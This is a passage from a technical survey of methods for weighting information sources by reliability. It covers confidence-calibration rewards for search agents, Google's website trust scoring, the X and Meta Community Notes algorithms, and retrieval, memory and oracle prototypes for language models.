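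$$1 + \beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] \text{ if right}, \qquad -\beta_2\,q^2 \text{ if wrong},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence matters. Suppose both are 1 and the agent is right with probability $p$. The derivative of its expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so it earns most by stating $q = p$. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, the best stated confidence is no longer exactly $p$.

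A simpler reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error in confidence. It also makes $q = p$ the best choice, but the expected reward is then $p^2$, compared with $p + p^2$ for the new one. On a hard question with $p = 0.2$, a genuine attempt earns 0.04 on average under the simpler reward, barely more than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the new reward, the attempt earns 0.24 on average. This probably explains why training with the simpler reward cut the small model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%, while accuracy with the new reward was 45.5%.

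During training, the agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. On a set of factual questions from outside the training data, the expected calibration error of three models fell from 0.610 to 0.192, from 0.441 to 0.150 and from 0.287 to 0.106, with almost no change in accuracy. Xuan and colleagues report that calibration also improved with a live web search service. The models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters. Because the reward applies to confidence in the final answer, the results don't show whether the agents learned which search results to distrust.

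The researchers trained a separate agent with the same reward for mathematics with code, so those results show that the method works on another task but do not show that the search agents' calibration carried over. The calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it fell only from 0.692 to 0.573, so the agent's confidence was still a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

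## Evidence from systems that weigh sources in use

A complete system has to find its sources, read their reports, set weights and produce an answer, and some of its sources may try to exploit the weights. Few such systems are both deployed and well documented. X and Meta run programmes that weigh the judgements of people who check posts. Google's 2015 scoring of websites was research on real web data, and the systems for language models described below are prototypes. Large systems like these provide evidence about millions of real sources, which laboratory experiments can't, but they usually lack an independent record of which reports were true.

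### Scoring websites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) estimated how often websites state correct facts, using 2.8 billion facts that Google's programs had extracted from more than 2 billion pages. Each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA.

The extraction programs made far more errors than the websites did. Suppose a site is right about 90% of its facts, but a program misreads 30% of them and returns a wrong value each time. A system that attributes every error to the site will estimate the site's accuracy at 63%. A language model that summarises documents can also introduce errors that a system wrongly attributes to the documents.

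In the paper's example, five programs read eight pages. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because of misreadings, the programs return each answer 12 times, so a plain count is a tie. But three of the programs tend to agree with each other, which suggests that many of the "Kenya" results from the other two are misreadings. The method separates false statements on the pages from misreadings by the programs by adding a layer to the kind of EM procedure used for the Dawid–Skene model. In each round, it first estimates whether each page really states each fact, based on which programs extracted it and how reliable those programs are. It then re-estimates the true values and the sources' accuracy as before, and updates the programs' error rates.

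The model assumes that a source that errs is equally likely to state any of $n$ false values, like the predictor in the multiple-choice test. A statement from a source with accuracy $A$ therefore has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{nA}{1-A} .$$

With $A = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, the ratio is 40, compared with 4 for a yes/no question. Agreement is stronger evidence here because two independent sites would rarely choose the same false value out of ten. The system still multiplies 40 by 40 even if one site copied the other. Dong and colleagues did not solve the problem of detecting copying among billions of pages.

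About three quarters of the pages supplied fewer than five facts, so one version of the method merged small sources from the same site. The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

To check the results, they compared extracted facts with Freebase, a public database. They counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase gave only other values for the same subject and property. They also counted impossible values as false, such as an athlete who weighs more than 1,000 pounds. The table shows the typical gap between the probability the system gave to a fact and the share of such facts that were true. (It is the square root of the paper's average squared gap.)

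| Method | Starting accuracies set to a default | Starting accuracies taken from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| Site and program errors not separated | 25 points | 7 points |
| Errors separated | 20 points | 6 points |
| Errors separated, small sources merged | 14 points | 6 points |

Outside knowledge improved calibration much more than the refinements to the model did. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the starting values came from the same labels used for the test.

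The table covers individual facts. The researchers had no record of the websites' true accuracy, so they drew 100 sites at random from those scoring above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off-topic or because the programs had misread them, not because the sites stated false facts. This supports the high scores, but it can't show whether sites that score 0.6 are right 60% of the time. The only check on low scores was a list of 15 celebrity gossip sites, all of which scored in the bottom half. Fourteen of them were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a site.

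A site about Hindi films can earn a high score by stating a trivial fact about each film, that its language is Hindi. Someone who wanted to spread a false claim could first publish thousands of such facts to raise their site's score, like the deceiver who sends accurate flood reports for a year.

### Raters and notes on X

Community Notes is X's programme for adding context to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. X also publishes the programme's code and data.

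The essay *Community Notes by X* explains the calculation. The algorithm treats a rating of note $n$ by contributor $u$, which runs from 0 to 1, as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n .$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generously the contributor rates, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the contributor's viewpoint matches the note's.

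Suppose equally generous contributors fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline rating is 0.5. The first camp rates a partisan note at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. A viewpoint of 0.4 for the note fully accounts for both ratings, so its helpfulness is 0. Both camps rate another note at 0.8, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.3. If 90% of raters belong to the first camp, a plain average would put the partisan note ahead, by 0.82 to 0.80.

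The viewpoint term therefore removes only the correlated errors that members of a camp share. A mistake that both camps make still raises a note's helpfulness, just as a wrong regional bulletin misleads every volunteer who reads it.

The system also scores the raters. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024 or earlier, a rater's score is

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t},$$

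where $t$ is the number of ratings that count, $s$ is how many of those matched the note's final status, and $h$ is how many extremely abusive notes the rater called helpful. The algorithm runs once, calculates these scores, and then runs again using only raters who score at least 0.66. Someone who matched the final status in 14 of 20 ratings scores 0.70 and stays in. Calling one extremely abusive note helpful would cut the score to 0.20. Raters who also write notes need at least five notes with a final status of "helpful" for every one with "not helpful".

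The final status comes from the system's own algorithm, so it is not an outcome in the sense used here. Suppose the final status is correct for only 60% of notes. A rater who always judges notes correctly would score about 0.60 and drop out of the second round, while one who guesses the consensus well could score close to 1. If the final status is correct for 90% of notes, the accurate rater stays. The score is useful only if the system's final statuses are already fairly accurate, which is the usual condition for belief-based updating.

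Some of the rules make manipulation harder, though they don't test whether the verdicts on notes are right. A rating generally counts towards the score only if the rater made it within 48 hours and before the note received a status, so raters can't gain standing by copying known verdicts. Authors can't improve their record by deleting unpopular notes.

The cut-off also discards information. Raters who score 0.67 and 0.99 both count in the second round, while a rater who scores 0.65 does not. If the scores were true accuracies on yes/no questions, log-odds weights would give the rater at 0.99 about 6.5 times as much influence as the rater at 0.67.

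Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated notes, so they knew which ones were helpful. The algorithm withheld a substantial share of the helpful notes, and its results depended heavily on how raters behaved. Researchers can measure these errors in a simulation but not from X's own data, though the measured size of the errors depends on how realistic the simulated raters are.

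Studies of real notes have also found gaps in coverage. ISD, a research organisation, sorted about 27,000 notes by topic and concluded that the programme often fails to adequately address the most consequential falsehoods. Its American branch told Meta's Oversight Board (2025) that many notes receive few or no ratings. The lack of ratings also limits what the system can learn about its raters, because a rating doesn't affect the rater's score if the note never receives a final status.

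The approach spread in 2025, when Meta started a similar programme. Meta's *Community Notes* page says that a note appears only after people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. We found no published evaluation that compares either company's treatment of raters with an independent record of which notes were true. We also found no such evaluation of the source weights in commercial AI search products.

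### Retrieval and memory prototypes

Prototypes for language models are easier to study because researchers can remove the weights and measure the difference. The retrieval system in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in July 2026, starts with the fixed factors for each type of source described earlier. The researchers tested it on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading claims. Across ten queries, the factors reduced these documents' appearances in the top five results from 16 to 14, although appearances rose on two queries. The false documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated", and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could give them more trusted labels.

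The system can also revise the factor for a type of source after each query by adding $0.05\,\delta$, keeping the factor between 0.10 and 1.00. The feedback $\delta$ is +0.3 if the type of source suits the question, −0.5 if the document is one of the planted false ones, and −0.1 otherwise. The researchers simulated this feedback using the correct labels, which a real system would not have. After ten queries, the factor had risen from 0.90 to 0.995 for government sources and from 0.75 to 0.775 for established news. The factors for peer-reviewed work and organisations' reports also rose. The four other types, including blogs and AI-generated text, kept their starting factors because the system never retrieved them, which is the problem of selective feedback.

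In the separate test with false documents, at least one false document reached the top five on every query. All the false documents were AI-generated or user-generated, so retrieving them during the feedback test would have lowered the factors for those types. The factors did not change, which suggests that the system did not retrieve those documents, so the feedback test never showed an unreliable source losing weight.

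Even with perfect feedback, these factors would not be reliability estimates. Suppose 70% of the documents of some type suit the question and the other 30% are deliberately false. The average feedback is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.06$, which is positive, so the factor drifts upwards until it reaches its maximum of 1.00. A running proportion of correct documents would instead settle at 0.70.

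*CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested source weights in a memory system for language models. The system stores records of past conversations and selects which ones the model sees when it answers a new question. It gives fixed weights of 0.74 to raw dialogue passages, 0.82 to passages that its rules select as especially informative, and 0.62 to the opening messages of a session. The researchers chose these numbers by hand and say they are not calibrated probabilities.

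| Weights in CALM | Accuracy on 500 questions |
|---|---|
| None (every source counts as 1) | 78.4% |
| The same for every source (0.75) | 78.9% |
| Different for each type of source | 79.6% |

With source-specific weights, the system answered six more questions correctly than with no weights, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. Under a standard test for paired results, that gain would be statistically significant only if no answer had changed from right to wrong. Uniform weights, which can't favour one source over another, produced almost half the gain, so distinguishing between sources added at most 0.7 points, which may be due to chance.

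These "sources" are also different records of the same conversation, so the test provides little evidence about choosing between a reliable website and an unreliable one. A separate score for whether each memory is still valid mattered more. If a user moves from Seattle to Boston, for example, the system lowers the old address's score. Removing this score from the selection step cut accuracy from 79.6% to 72.4%.

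*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that breaks a model's answer into claims and checks whether each retrieved web page supports or contradicts them. The method then gives the model any conflicts it found and prompts it to answer again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%.

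The method treats all documents equally, so the researchers also tried asking a model to judge each document's trustworthiness first. Accuracy rose only to 85.19%, which is about one more correct answer on a test of fewer than 800 questions. The test measured only final accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model misjudged the documents or judged them well and then didn't use those judgements.

In one failure, the model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several documents that looked authoritative contradicted it. Models can make good use of a correct outside judgement about a source, at least in invented cases. Schlichtkrull (2025) tested 19 models in *Attacks by Content* and found that warnings about a source sharply reduced how often the models passed on its false or misleading content.

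### A prototype tested on real outcomes

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and someone must later decide what happened. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models this task for 1,189 questions that the market operator Kalshi had already settled. The models read the same search results, and Kalshi's decisions provided an independent record of the right answers.

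A majority vote among the models was right 82.93% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 83.43%. The weighting corrected seven answers and made one correct answer wrong, a difference that could still be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Letting the models debate before voting lowered accuracy to 76.11%, partly because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

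Kota did not weight the models by their past accuracy, but doing so would have made no difference overall. The three models were right 81.2%, 82.3% and 82.4% of the time, so their log-odds weights would have been almost equal and any two would always have outvoted the third. Weighting the models by their accuracy on each subject might have helped more. On the 80 election questions, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time and the confidence-weighted vote was right 91.3% of the time, a difference of three questions.
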